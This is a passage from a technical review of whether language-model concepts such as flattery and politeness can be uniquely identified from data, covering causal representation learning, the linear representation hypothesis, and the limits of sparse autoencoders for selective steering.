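*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) points out that before-and-after pairs carry much more information than separate collections of texts, because they show how each case changed. Suppose someone raises the flattery of a text by 1 and changes nothing else. In the rotated description, u and v both rise by 0.71. If we know that only one concept changed, we can reject u and v as the concepts, even without knowing which concept changed.

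*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem of this kind for pairs that share some factors and differ in the rest. The learner needs to know how many factors differ, but not which. The factors must be independent, and for every factor there must be two possible sets of shared factors that have only that factor in common. Under these conditions, unlimited pairs give elementwise identification. The team trained more than 15,000 models on five image datasets and found that pairs made disentanglement reliable. They could also choose good models without labels, which the earlier study of unpaired images had failed to do. They concede that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice.

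The concepts don't have to be independent in the version by Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*. Here the same unknown shifts δ₁, …, δₘ apply to every example. The learner looks for an encoder f that turns each shift into a constant change,

f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ,

where x̃ₖ is the example after the k-th shift and δ′ₖ is the learner's guess at the shift. If the shifts cover all the dimensions, this forces f to recover the concepts up to an affine transformation. A curved encoder would turn the same shift into different changes at different starting points. If each shift changes only one concept and the learner uses guesses of the same kind, the result is elementwise identification.

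Shifts that change separate blocks of concepts give blockwise identification, and overlapping blocks allow finer identification. Suppose one group of rewrites changes flattery and politeness together, and another changes flattery and formality. Only flattery is in both blocks, so by the theorem, it can be separated from politeness and formality.

Such pairs can also rule out r. Raising formality by 1, before it affects politeness, changes c₁ by 1 and leaves c₂ unchanged. In the rival description, it changes both c₁ and r, so a learner who knows that only one variable changed can reject that description. Ahuja and colleagues rely on this timing. They compare a scene just before and just after someone moves a ball, and ignore what happens later if the ball rolls off the table. A piece of writing has no moment when its formality has changed but its politeness has yet to respond, so a rewriter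 has to make the text more formal while keeping its politeness constant. That is the same selective edit the editor wanted to learn.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) does allow an intervention on one variable to affect others. Its pairs show a system before and after a perfect intervention on one unknown variable, with all other sources of randomness unchanged. If every variable is the target in some of the pairs, the data determine the variables and the causal graph, up to relabelling and a separate rescaling of each variable. The reason is similar to the one in the politeness example. A perfect intervention draws a new value for its target that is independent of the earlier state, so a candidate variable that mixed in another variable would still depend partly on that state.

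Before-and-after pairs also identify less when the interventions are imperfect. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) describes an earlier result in which such pairs identify only the variables that are unchanged and not downstream of the intervention. In realistic scenes, some variables may also never change on their own. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) is a test with more complex images in which only certain properties of objects have before-and-after pairs. The methods available at the time had difficulty identifying the latent structure.

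For language models, the natural pairs are texts and their rewrites. A later method, the sparse shift autoencoder, applies the same idea to differences between activations. A model can produce many rewrites, but they often change more than the instruction asks for, as the sycophantic rewrites by Bohacek and colleagues did. The theorem by Ahuja and colleagues also requires the rewrites to add the same amount of flattery to every text, which is hard when a reply already calls the user a genius.

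### Recovering only the concepts of interest

All these results are about recovering every latent variable, and text may have thousands. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) covers recovering only a chosen list of concepts. It defines a concept as a direction a in some latent space, and the degree to which a text with latent vector z has that concept as the inner product ⟨a, z⟩. For n concepts, n + 2 data sets are typically enough, one ordinary and n + 1 filtered. For five concepts in a latent space with 1,000 dimensions, that means about seven data sets, where most earlier theorems would require about 1,000.

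To filter the texts, a rater estimates how polite each one is, with a normally distributed error, and we keep those whose estimate matches a chosen value. The ratio of a text's density in the filtered collection to its density in the ordinary one depends only on ⟨a, z⟩, because the unknown mixing function and the distribution of all the other concepts cancel, much as the stretching did in the comparison of genres. The filters must also differ enough from one another, and for any two concepts on the list, some filter must involve the first without the second. Under these assumptions, the learner recovers the value of each listed concept up to order, scale and a shift.

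Keeping only polite texts differs from intervening on politeness because it also leaves us with more formal texts, since formality makes text polite. Filtering can still separate c₂ from r, because a filter on politeness produces a density ratio that depends on c₂ alone. This requires the rater's errors to be independent of everything else in the text. If the rater rates formal texts as more polite than they are, the filter selects for something like r, and the theorem still holds but recovers that concept instead of c₂.

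This is probably the easiest evidence to collect for a language model, because people and classifiers already score large collections of text. It lets an editor read the listed concepts, but it doesn't determine how to change the latent vector to edit one. For example, many changes lower flattery by 1 and leave politeness alone, and these changes can have different effects on concepts outside the list. Rajendran and colleagues state that their data give no information about those concepts.

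They also tried a related idea on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, to make its answers more truthful. An existing method builds a steering vector from pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. Averaging over diverse pairs should cancel the other differences between the answers, but only if those differences are unrelated to truth. If the true answers tended to be longer, for example, the vector would also encode length.

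Rajendran and colleagues gave more weight to the pairs that most resembled the current question. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness was 25.7 percent without steering, 28.8 percent with the plain average and 29.5 percent with the weighted one. The weighted average also moved the model further from its original predictions, with a divergence of 0.41 compared with 0.27 for the plain average. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers assumed that the model represents truth as a direction.

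### Simplicity in place of experiments

Researchers have more recently tried to identify concepts without interventions or labelled settings. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, assume that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, meaning the one with the fewest links between concepts for images, or the most compressed set of discrete concept states for text. Under these and further conditions, they prove elementwise identification for models in which high-level concepts depend on particular arrangements of low-level ones, as a bicycle depends on the arrangement of its wheels, frame and handlebars.

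The theorem covers discrete concepts, which makes it more relevant to text than results that need continuous variables. An editor could also apply it to an existing model without finding a way to intervene on flattery. But the theorem relies on an assumption of simplicity instead of experiments, and observational data can't confirm that assumption. In the example with r, a preference for fewer links would not help, because c₂ and r each have one link from formality. In the paper's main experiments, Kong and colleagues extract graphs of visual concepts from text-to-image models and use them to control the images.

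## Does training on next-word prediction pin down a model's representations?

The formula that a language model uses to predict the next token limits what training can settle about its activations. By the final layer, the model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector f(x). It also stores a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to

exp(f(x)·g(y)),

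where the dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it can't distinguish between two models with the same dot products.

Many models have the same dot products. Take any invertible matrix M, replace f(x) with Mf(x), and replace g(y) with M⁻ᵀg(y), where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. Then

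(Mf)·(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = f·g,

and every probability stays the same. For example, M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds the second coordinate of f to the first, and its inverse transpose subtracts the first coordinate of g from the second. If f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3), the new vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and both pairs have a dot product of 5.

Suppose that in the original model, adding (1, 0) to f raises flattery and adding (0, 1) raises politeness, so the two directions are at right angles. In the new model they become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although both models give every text the same probability. So you can't tell from the angle between two concept directions whether the concepts are independent.

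The effect of an edit carries over to the new model. Adding (0, 1) in the original model raises the dot product with g = (1, 3) by 3, and adding (1, 1) in the new model raises the dot product with (1, 2) by 3 as well. Both edits change politeness and leave flattery alone. But suppose an editor of the new model assumes that independent concepts must be at right angles, and so removes from (1, 1) the part that lies along the flattery direction. This leaves (0, 1), which corresponds to (−1, 1) in the original model, so the edit now lowers flattery by 1 as well as raising politeness by 1.

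Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear transformation preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, and uniform rescaling still changes lengths, including the size of a steering vector.

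Yao and colleagues also show that probes and steering vectors change differently. When f becomes Mf, a steering vector v becomes Mv, but a probe w becomes M⁻ᵀw. In the new model, the probe for flattery is therefore (1, −1), but the steering vector that raises it is (1, 0). Using the probe as a steering vector would raise flattery by 2 and lower politeness by 1. They cite published work that adds probe weights to activations this way.

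Someone editing a single model might care only about the angles in that model. Yao and colleagues accept that those angles are facts about the model, but argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion from them has to show that they stay the same across training runs. They also note that a model's design constrains some parts less than others. Inside an attention head, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, "query" and "key" vectors are compared by dot products. Any invertible linear transformation of the queries, with the matching change to the keys, leaves the model's output unchanged, so cosines between keys can differ between two models that compute the same function. The transformation doesn't change the activations that pass from layer to layer, where editors usually add steering vectors.

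### Models that make the same predictions

The formula also limits how much two models with the same predictions can differ. Suppose one has vectors f and g, the other has f′ and g′, and both give every token the same probability after every text. Divide the probability of token a by that of token b. The normalising constants cancel, and taking logarithms gives

f′(x)·[g′(a) − g′(b)] = f(x)·[g(a) − g(b)].

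Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for f′(x). If there are as many independent equations as f′ has coordinates, we can solve for f′(x), and the solution is the same matrix times f(x) for every text x. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) uses this argument to prove that the two representations are linear transformations of each other. It calls the need for enough independent token differences the diversity condition. A model whose representation has 4,096 coordinates needs 4,097 suitable tokens, and vocabularies contain tens of thousands.

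Real models never have exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues tested how closely the result holds in practice. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for the linear maps that best aligned each pair of models. The last layers agreed much better than three earlier layers. In experiments with small image models, agreement improved with more data and larger networks.

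The proof also shows how two models could make nearly identical predictions and still have considerably different activations. Solving the equations means dividing by the token differences. If all tokens differ by only 0.01 along some direction, a mismatch of 0.01 in the log-probability ratios allows a mismatch of 1 in the activations along that direction.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models' vectors to have different numbers of coordinates. They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products are linear transformations of each other. Suppose that f has three coordinates but the token vectors differ from one another only in the first two. The third coordinate then adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the probabilities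 unchanged. A second model could store any function of the text there and still make the same predictions. A probe might detect flattery perfectly from the third coordinate of the final layer, but changing that coordinate would have no effect on the next word.

They also prove that certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose a model is asked "Is the text written in English?" after a passage. The model has the property if applying a fixed linear map and a shift to the vector for the passage alone gives the vector from which it would answer. The result requires the property to depend only on the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. Under that condition, finding the property tells us something about the model's behaviour and not just about its coordinates.

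Some geometric patterns also correspond to patterns in a model's probabilities. Researchers have often found that the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part of the vectors that affects predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds between the words in one pair are proportional to the log-odds between the words in the other across all contexts. Outside that part, vectors that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in another.

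These results require the two models to share a vocabulary and to agree exactly. Marconato and colleagues explain why training can't guarantee exact agreement, even with unlimited data. The exponential formula gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, but many strings never occur in real text, so no model of this form can match the true distribution perfectly.

This is affine identification at best, so an editor still doesn't know which direction changes only flattery. Elementwise identification needs a further assumption, such as the sparsity that sparse autoencoders rely on. The result also compares models only with each other, and two models' representations could match perfectly while both mix flattery and politeness nonlinearly.

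### From predictions to concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, add the missing link to concepts. They assume that discrete latent concepts, which may cause one another, generate both the text so far and the next token. Take flattery and politeness as two yes-or-no concepts. They have four combinations, and any text makes some of these more probable than others. Under the theorem's conditions, the model's final vector is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of those probabilities:

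f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where the list runs through every combination cᵢ of concept values, and A and b are the same for every text. The vector therefore reflects how strongly the text so far points to each combination, and a steering vector for flattery would shift those log-probabilities.

The theorem is unusually well suited to text because it allows discrete concepts and doesn't require the text to determine them exactly. Besides diversity, it requires that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that each token used in the diversity condition reveal little about them by itself. Liu and colleagues consider this last condition natural because many tokens can express the same concept. But a word like "idiot" reveals a good deal about politeness, so the proof would have to rely on more neutral tokens.

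Recovering the concepts from the vector is hard when the concepts have more combinations than the vector has numbers. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts, for example, have 8,192 combinations, twice the length of a 4,096-number vector. The matrix A then has no inverse, so different probabilities can produce the same vector unless they follow some further pattern, as they would if the concepts were independent given the text. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with their theory on simulated data and on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

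### Causally separable concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions. One is that changing a concept always moves a vector in the same direction, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". Another is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others, which is what someone editing the model wants.

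"Others" can't mean every other concept, because some concepts exclude each other. For example, a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. English or French and male or female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

They define the direction of a concept W in the token vectors, γ_W, by word pairs that differ only in W. If v is the direction that changes W when added to f(x), then for every concept Z that is causally separable from W,

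v·γ_W > 0 and v·γ_Z = 0.

Each of these dot products pairs a vector for texts with a vector for tokens, so a change of basis doesn't affect it. In the remixed model, the politeness edit is (1, 1) and the token direction for flattery is (1, −1), so their dot product is still 0. An editor can therefore use the condition to test whether an edit is selective, without relying on the angle between the two edits.

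It also shows when a selective edit exists at the final layer. Some v satisfies both conditions if and only if γ_W is not a linear combination of the token directions for the other concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this requirement "causal selectivity" and includes it in its definition of a linear concept, so a concept that has no selective edit is by definition not linear.

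### The causal inner product

It is easy to list word pairs such as "king" and "queen", but hard to find pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a way to turn token directions into edit directions. They define a causal inner product, which measures angles so that causally separable concepts are at right angles, and prove that it converts one kind of direction into the other, given enough separable concepts.

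To estimate it, they assume that among words drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′ and v = Σ⁻¹γ_W,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. The formula amounts to "whitening" the space, or rescaling it until the token vectors spread equally in all directions. A change of basis alters Σ along with the token vectors, so the result stays the same. The assumption doesn't single out one inner product, though. In d dimensions it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

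They tested the method on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For all but one concept, the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs pointed in a common direction much more consistently than random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts had directions nearly at right angles under the new measure, and many of the exceptions made sense. For example, capitalisation overlapped with several of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

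Park and colleagues then tried an edit on the prompt "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the gender direction to the final vector, "queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The edit raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" against "king", so it changed gender without changing capitalisation.

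This edit is selective but very simple. At the final layer, adding αv changes the log-odds of two tokens by exactly α times the dot product of v with the difference between their vectors, whatever the text. The result can therefore be calculated from the stored token vectors without running the model. The test confirms that the estimated directions for gender and capitalisation are separate, but doesn't show how the rest of the network would respond to such an edit.

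### Right angles by default

The near-right angles are weaker evidence than they appear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) repeats the analysis from a follow-up paper by Park's group, which applies the same whitening to hierarchies of concepts, and adds categories that should not have produced right angles. Joy and sadness were at roughly right angles instead of pointing in opposite directions. So were made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Even random token vectors from an untrained model produced the same pattern.

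With no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can put all the token vectors at exact right angles, so any categories that share no tokens will also look independent. Real vocabularies are larger, but random vectors in high dimensions are still nearly perpendicular. Their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 0.016 for vectors with 4,096 entries. We would therefore expect a cosine near zero even if the model had learned nothing about how the concepts relate.

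If v·γ_Z is close to zero, the edit will hardly change Z at the final layer, so the small dot product is useful to an editor even if training didn't produce it. The criticism applies to the further claim that the geometry shows which concepts the model represents as independent.

Ordinary cosines may also be more informative than the change-of-basis argument suggests. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, note that cosines sometimes reflect meaning reasonably well, although the training objective doesn't determine them. In a simplified model of language, they show that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular. If so, the angles depend on how the model was trained as well as on what it predicts.

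In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) respond to the whitening problem by examining pairs of directions that are not at right angles. They studied the directions between all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models with four to eight billion parameters. Most directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the remaining overlap tended to follow linguistic similarity. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. Whitening alone would not explain why related languages in particular overlap.

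Their edits also gave only limited control over the text the models went on to write, even when they changed next-token predictions as intended. Adding a language direction shifted the log-odds of individual words the right way, and more strongly at higher strengths, but the results depended heavily on the context and on how the words split into tokens.

### More concepts than dimensions

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the idea that each concept has a fixed direction but drop the requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular. They point out that three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in a two-dimensional space, under any inner product. The editing condition leads to the same problem. If flattery, politeness and formality have the token directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), an edit that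 leaves politeness and formality unchanged must be perpendicular to both (0, 1) and (1, 1). The only such edit is the zero vector, which leaves flattery unchanged too.

A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but the model may represent many more concepts than that. If so, different combinations of concept changes can produce the same difference between two activations. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes steering unpredictable for individual texts. They compare the activations for a prompt with and without an instruction to express a concept, and treat the difference as the central axis of a cylinder. A steering vector usually has one component along this axis and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component can help or hinder the edit, depending on the mixture of concepts in the text, and the difference in activations isn't enough to determine which.

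They tested this on 100 concepts in two small models, editing about one-third and two-thirds of the way through the layers. When they shrank the part across the axis, the target concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the output also stayed coherent for longer. Texts with similar difference vectors did not respond to steering at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034). This fits their explanation, but it could also come from later layers responding nonlinearly to the edit, or from noise in the scoring.

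### The final layer and the middle layers

The theorems cover only the final layer, but editors often steer the middle layers, as Gao and colleagues did. The formula at the start of this section applies to the last layer's output. An activation in a middle layer still has to pass through many nonlinear steps, so there is no fixed token vector to take its dot product with. Two models with identical predictions could have middle layers related by a nonlinear map, or by no simple map.

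*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments nevertheless find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one broad study of a 28-layer model, probing and steering for behaviours including sycophancy and refusal worked best at layer 15. Nobody has a settled explanation for this. The middle layers may well contain directions suitable for editing, but results about the final layer are not evidence that they do.

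Lee and colleagues also find that researchers use the hypothesis too loosely to test it. The strong version, that networks represent all features as single directions, is false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that networks represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state the model, layer, feature and data each time they use the hypothesis, and separate the claim that a probe can read a feature from the claim that the model uses it.

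Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on how the researcher defines it. Researchers probed a small model trained on the board game Othello for whether each square held a black or a white piece, and linear probes reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When they probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent. Someone who tries to edit a model and finds no direction for flattery may likewise have chosen the wrong description of what the model represents.

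Flattery also fits Park and colleagues' definitions poorly, because they require pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept. Golechha and colleagues note that sycophancy and truthfulness have no obvious such pairs. A compliment takes several words, and whether it is flattery depends on what it praises. Without these pairs, γ_W is undefined for flattery, so an editor can't use the dot-product test to check whether an edit is selective.

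## Do sparse autoencoders recover a unique set of concepts?

Next-word prediction determines a model's final activations only up to an unknown linear transformation, so it doesn't determine which direction changes flattery alone. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) choose among the possible transformations by assuming that, although a model may represent many thousands of concepts, only a few matter for any one piece of text. For example, a reply about tax law may be formal and polite, but it probably isn't also sarcastic, in Portuguese and about sailing.

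### Superposition and the SAE objective

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space together with a strength, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, so any further features have to overlap with others. Measuring the strength of one feature then also picks up part of the features it overlaps with, which researchers call interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which small networks represent features in overlapping directions when those features are rarely active, because rare features seldom interfere.

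An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + b. The columns of D are the directions in the SAE's dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

where the first term measures the rebuilding error and the second penalises active features. Another common version, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. Neither version refers to concepts, so the columns of D will match the concepts only if the sparsest explanation of the activations is also the true one.

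### When a sparse explanation is unique

Suppose first that we know the directions and want only the strengths. Let every direction have length 1, and let no two have a cosine larger than μ in size. If two different sets of at most k active features produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Take the direction with the largest coefficient, a. The others have to cancel it, but each of them contributes at most μa along it, and there are at most 2k − 1 of them. They therefore can't cancel it if

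μ(2k − 1) < 1,

and the sparse explanation is then unique. If no cosine exceeds 0.1, for example, an activation with up to five active features has only one explanation that sparse.

This argument covers too few active features to apply to real SAEs. Among 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.015, so the argument covers at most 33 active features. Bohacek and colleagues used a dictionary of that size, and about 91 features were active on an average input. Stronger conditions on the dictionary allow more active features. Suitable random dictionaries meet these conditions, but someone would have to check whether a trained dictionary does too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high overlap between directions as probably unavoidable in language models. If so, several sparse combinations could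 reconstruct the same activation.

An SAE also has to learn the directions, which requires the features to occur in varied combinations. If flattery and politeness always appeared together in the same proportion, the activations would contain only the sum of their two directions. A dictionary with one combined feature would then explain the data with fewer active features than a dictionary with the two true features.

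*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the data determine the feature directions, even when there are more features than dimensions and the number of features is unknown. Each activation must contain only a small, fixed number of features, each feature must be reasonably strong when present, and the directions must be nearly perpendicular. Any two features must also rarely occur together, so that among the activations containing one, the share that also contains the other is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. Any other dictionary that fits the data and meets the same conditions then closely matches the true one, except that its features may be in a different order or scaled differently, and several of them may add up to one true feature.

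The limit on co-occurrence is very strict for concepts like flattery and politeness. With 65,536 features, 1/√n is about 0.4 percent, so far fewer than one in 250 flattering replies could also be polite. In a simulation with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 6 percent, Chen and colleagues' training method recovered sharply fewer features as co-occurrence approached that value.

### What the training objective recovers

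Even when the data have a unique sparse explanation, an SAE may not find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights that minimise reconstruction error for SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights. In one of its examples, one feature has its own dimension and two others share a dimension in opposite directions. The first could be formality, and the other two flattery and criticism. Sharing saves space if a text rarely contains both, but a review might flatter an author and criticise the book. If the review's formality is 0.5, its flattery 1.0 and its criticism 0.8, the shared dimension contains only the difference, 0.2. The SAE returns 0.5 for formality, 0.2 for flattery and 0 for criticism, so it misses the criticism and makes formality look like the strongest feature.

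In that case the activation had lost the information, but the encoder can also fail when the activation still contains it. Cui and colleagues' second example has three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. If their strengths are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, no other combination of two non-negative strengths gives the same activation. The SAE has the correct directions, but from each feature's strength its encoder subtracts half the strength of each other feature, then sets negative results to zero, so it returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

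Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear when almost every activation contains at most one feature and no two feature directions have a positive cosine. If the dictionary also has exactly as many entries as there are features, the solution is unique up to the order of the entries. They also propose giving less weight to dimensions that mix more features, which made the learned features easier to interpret in their experiments.

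Chen and colleagues study a different training method, which adjusts each feature's activation threshold to control how often the feature fires. They prove that a simplified version finds every feature if the true directions are random and further conditions hold. In their test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full version found features that were more consistent across training runs than TopK's. The proof doesn't cover the full version, and the Qwen model's true features are unknown.

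### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the true concepts. If the activations determined a unique dictionary and training reliably found it, two runs that differed only in their random seed would find the same features. However, *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose (2025) as evidence that different seeds often give substantially different feature sets. An editor who finds a flattery feature in one run therefore can't assume that a second run would contain it.

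How much SAEs agree depends on the SAEs and on what counts as a match. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues with two SAEs of 3,072 features each. For 94 percent of the features in the first SAE, the second had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. This threshold is generous, since the rotated concept u from the earlier example, an equal blend of flattery and politeness, has a cosine of 0.71 with flattery and would count as a match.

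Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run, which resembles blockwise identification.

High agreement between runs can also be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung found that one type of SAE seemed very stable because every run started from the same dictionary. When they started the runs independently, its stability advantage disappeared. Even independent runs can agree on the wrong features if the training objective favours the same mistake each time.

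### Splitting and absorption

One such mistake is feature splitting, where an SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Some splits may reflect real distinctions in the model, such as between flattering the user's question and flattering the user's plan. Others come from the SAE's training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data made from two clusters, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. Turning off only one of the narrower features would leave most of the original feature in place.

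Absorption is worse for selective editing. Suppose that politeness and flattery have perpendicular directions p and f, and that flattery occurs only in polite texts. A correct dictionary has one feature for each, so a flattering text activates both. Chanin and colleagues showed that a different dictionary reconstructs every text just as well with fewer active features, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Its first feature fires only on texts that are polite but not flattering. Its second has the direction p + f and fires on flattering texts, so no text activates more than one feature.

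If an editor turns off the second feature to remove flattery, the activation falls from p + f to zero, which also removes the politeness. More data won't fix this, because the wrong dictionary has the lower loss. The example doesn't depend on superposition, since the two directions don't overlap.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One SAE feature fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. Turning off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Average absorption rates across many SAEs reached about 35 percent, and they rose as dictionaries became larger and sparser. Smaller dictionaries tend instead to merge correlated features. The measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on hand-chosen thresholds.

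### Correct directions that never fire

Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary has a high enough cosine similarity to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether such matches can also be used to control the network. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions, then trained two SAEs on its activations, one good and one deliberately poor. The network compressed 22 of the features well. For each feature, Bal checked whether the matching SAE feature fired when the true one was present, and measured the effect of turning the SAE feature off or forcing it on.

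With a threshold of 0.90, the good SAE recovered all 22 features and the poor one 18. But two of the matches in the good SAE and three in the poor one never fired when the true feature was present. (The paper's headline figure of 77 percent comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the poor SAE's 22 best matches never fired. Only one of those 17 had passed the threshold.)

The two silent matches in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. In each case, the toy network had stored two features in opposite directions, as in the example of flattery and criticism, and the SAE had learned one direction for both. The SAE's encoder sets negative values to zero, so the SAE feature fired for only one of the two, and turning it off had no effect on the other. But pushing the activation in the direction opposite to the SAE feature's raised the other feature's output by more than 200 times the average change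 in the remaining features. An editor can therefore use an SAE feature to add a concept precisely even when that SAE feature can't detect the concept.

Bal also ran the test on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by sets of prompts. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those never fired. One SAE direction was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The sample is too small to estimate how common these problems are in language models.

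### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of paired texts, and applies sparsity to those differences instead of to whole texts. A text may involve a great many concepts, but two similar texts differ in only some of them. The method doesn't require knowing which concepts changed in a pair.

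Let δ list the changes in the concepts that vary within at least some pairs. The autoencoder has a linear encoder and decoder, each with a constant shift. It has to rebuild the activation differences while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in its code at or below a limit β. The theory needs four assumptions:

1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts, h = Ac, which is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The activation difference for a pair is then Aδ.
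2. Different values of δ always produce different activation differences. The varying concepts therefore can't outnumber the dimensions of the activation.
3. The changes span every dimension of δ. This would fail if flattery and politeness always changed in the same proportion.
4. The changes are varied enough. For every concept, each of the others must change in some pairs where that concept stays fixed. When several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes must also vary continuously, without a fixed relation between them.

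Their first proposition is that, under the first three assumptions, an autoencoder that minimises reconstruction error recovers δ up to an invertible linear transformation. This is affine identification, and it doesn't require sparsity. The second proposition adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of changed concepts. The autoencoder then recovers δ up to reordering and rescaling, which is elementwise identification, so each decoder column is a steering vector for one concept.

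If a third of the pairs differ only in flattery, a third only in politeness, and a third in both, an average of 4/3 concepts change per pair. Suppose the learner replaces politeness with r, the wrong variable from the earlier example, which is politeness plus half of flattery. A change in flattery alone now changes both coordinates, a change in politeness alone still changes one, and a change in both concepts almost always changes two. The average rises to 5/3, which exceeds the limit, so the learner can reject r.

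The same argument works for any number of concepts. In an invertible remix, we can assign each learned coordinate a different concept that it depends on. The coordinate almost always changes when that concept does, so the average count can't fall below the true one. If the coordinate depends on a second concept as well, it also changes in pairs where the second changes and the first doesn't. The fourth assumption guarantees that such pairs exist. Every remix that mixes concepts therefore has a higher count than the true solution, while reordering and rescaling leave the count unchanged.

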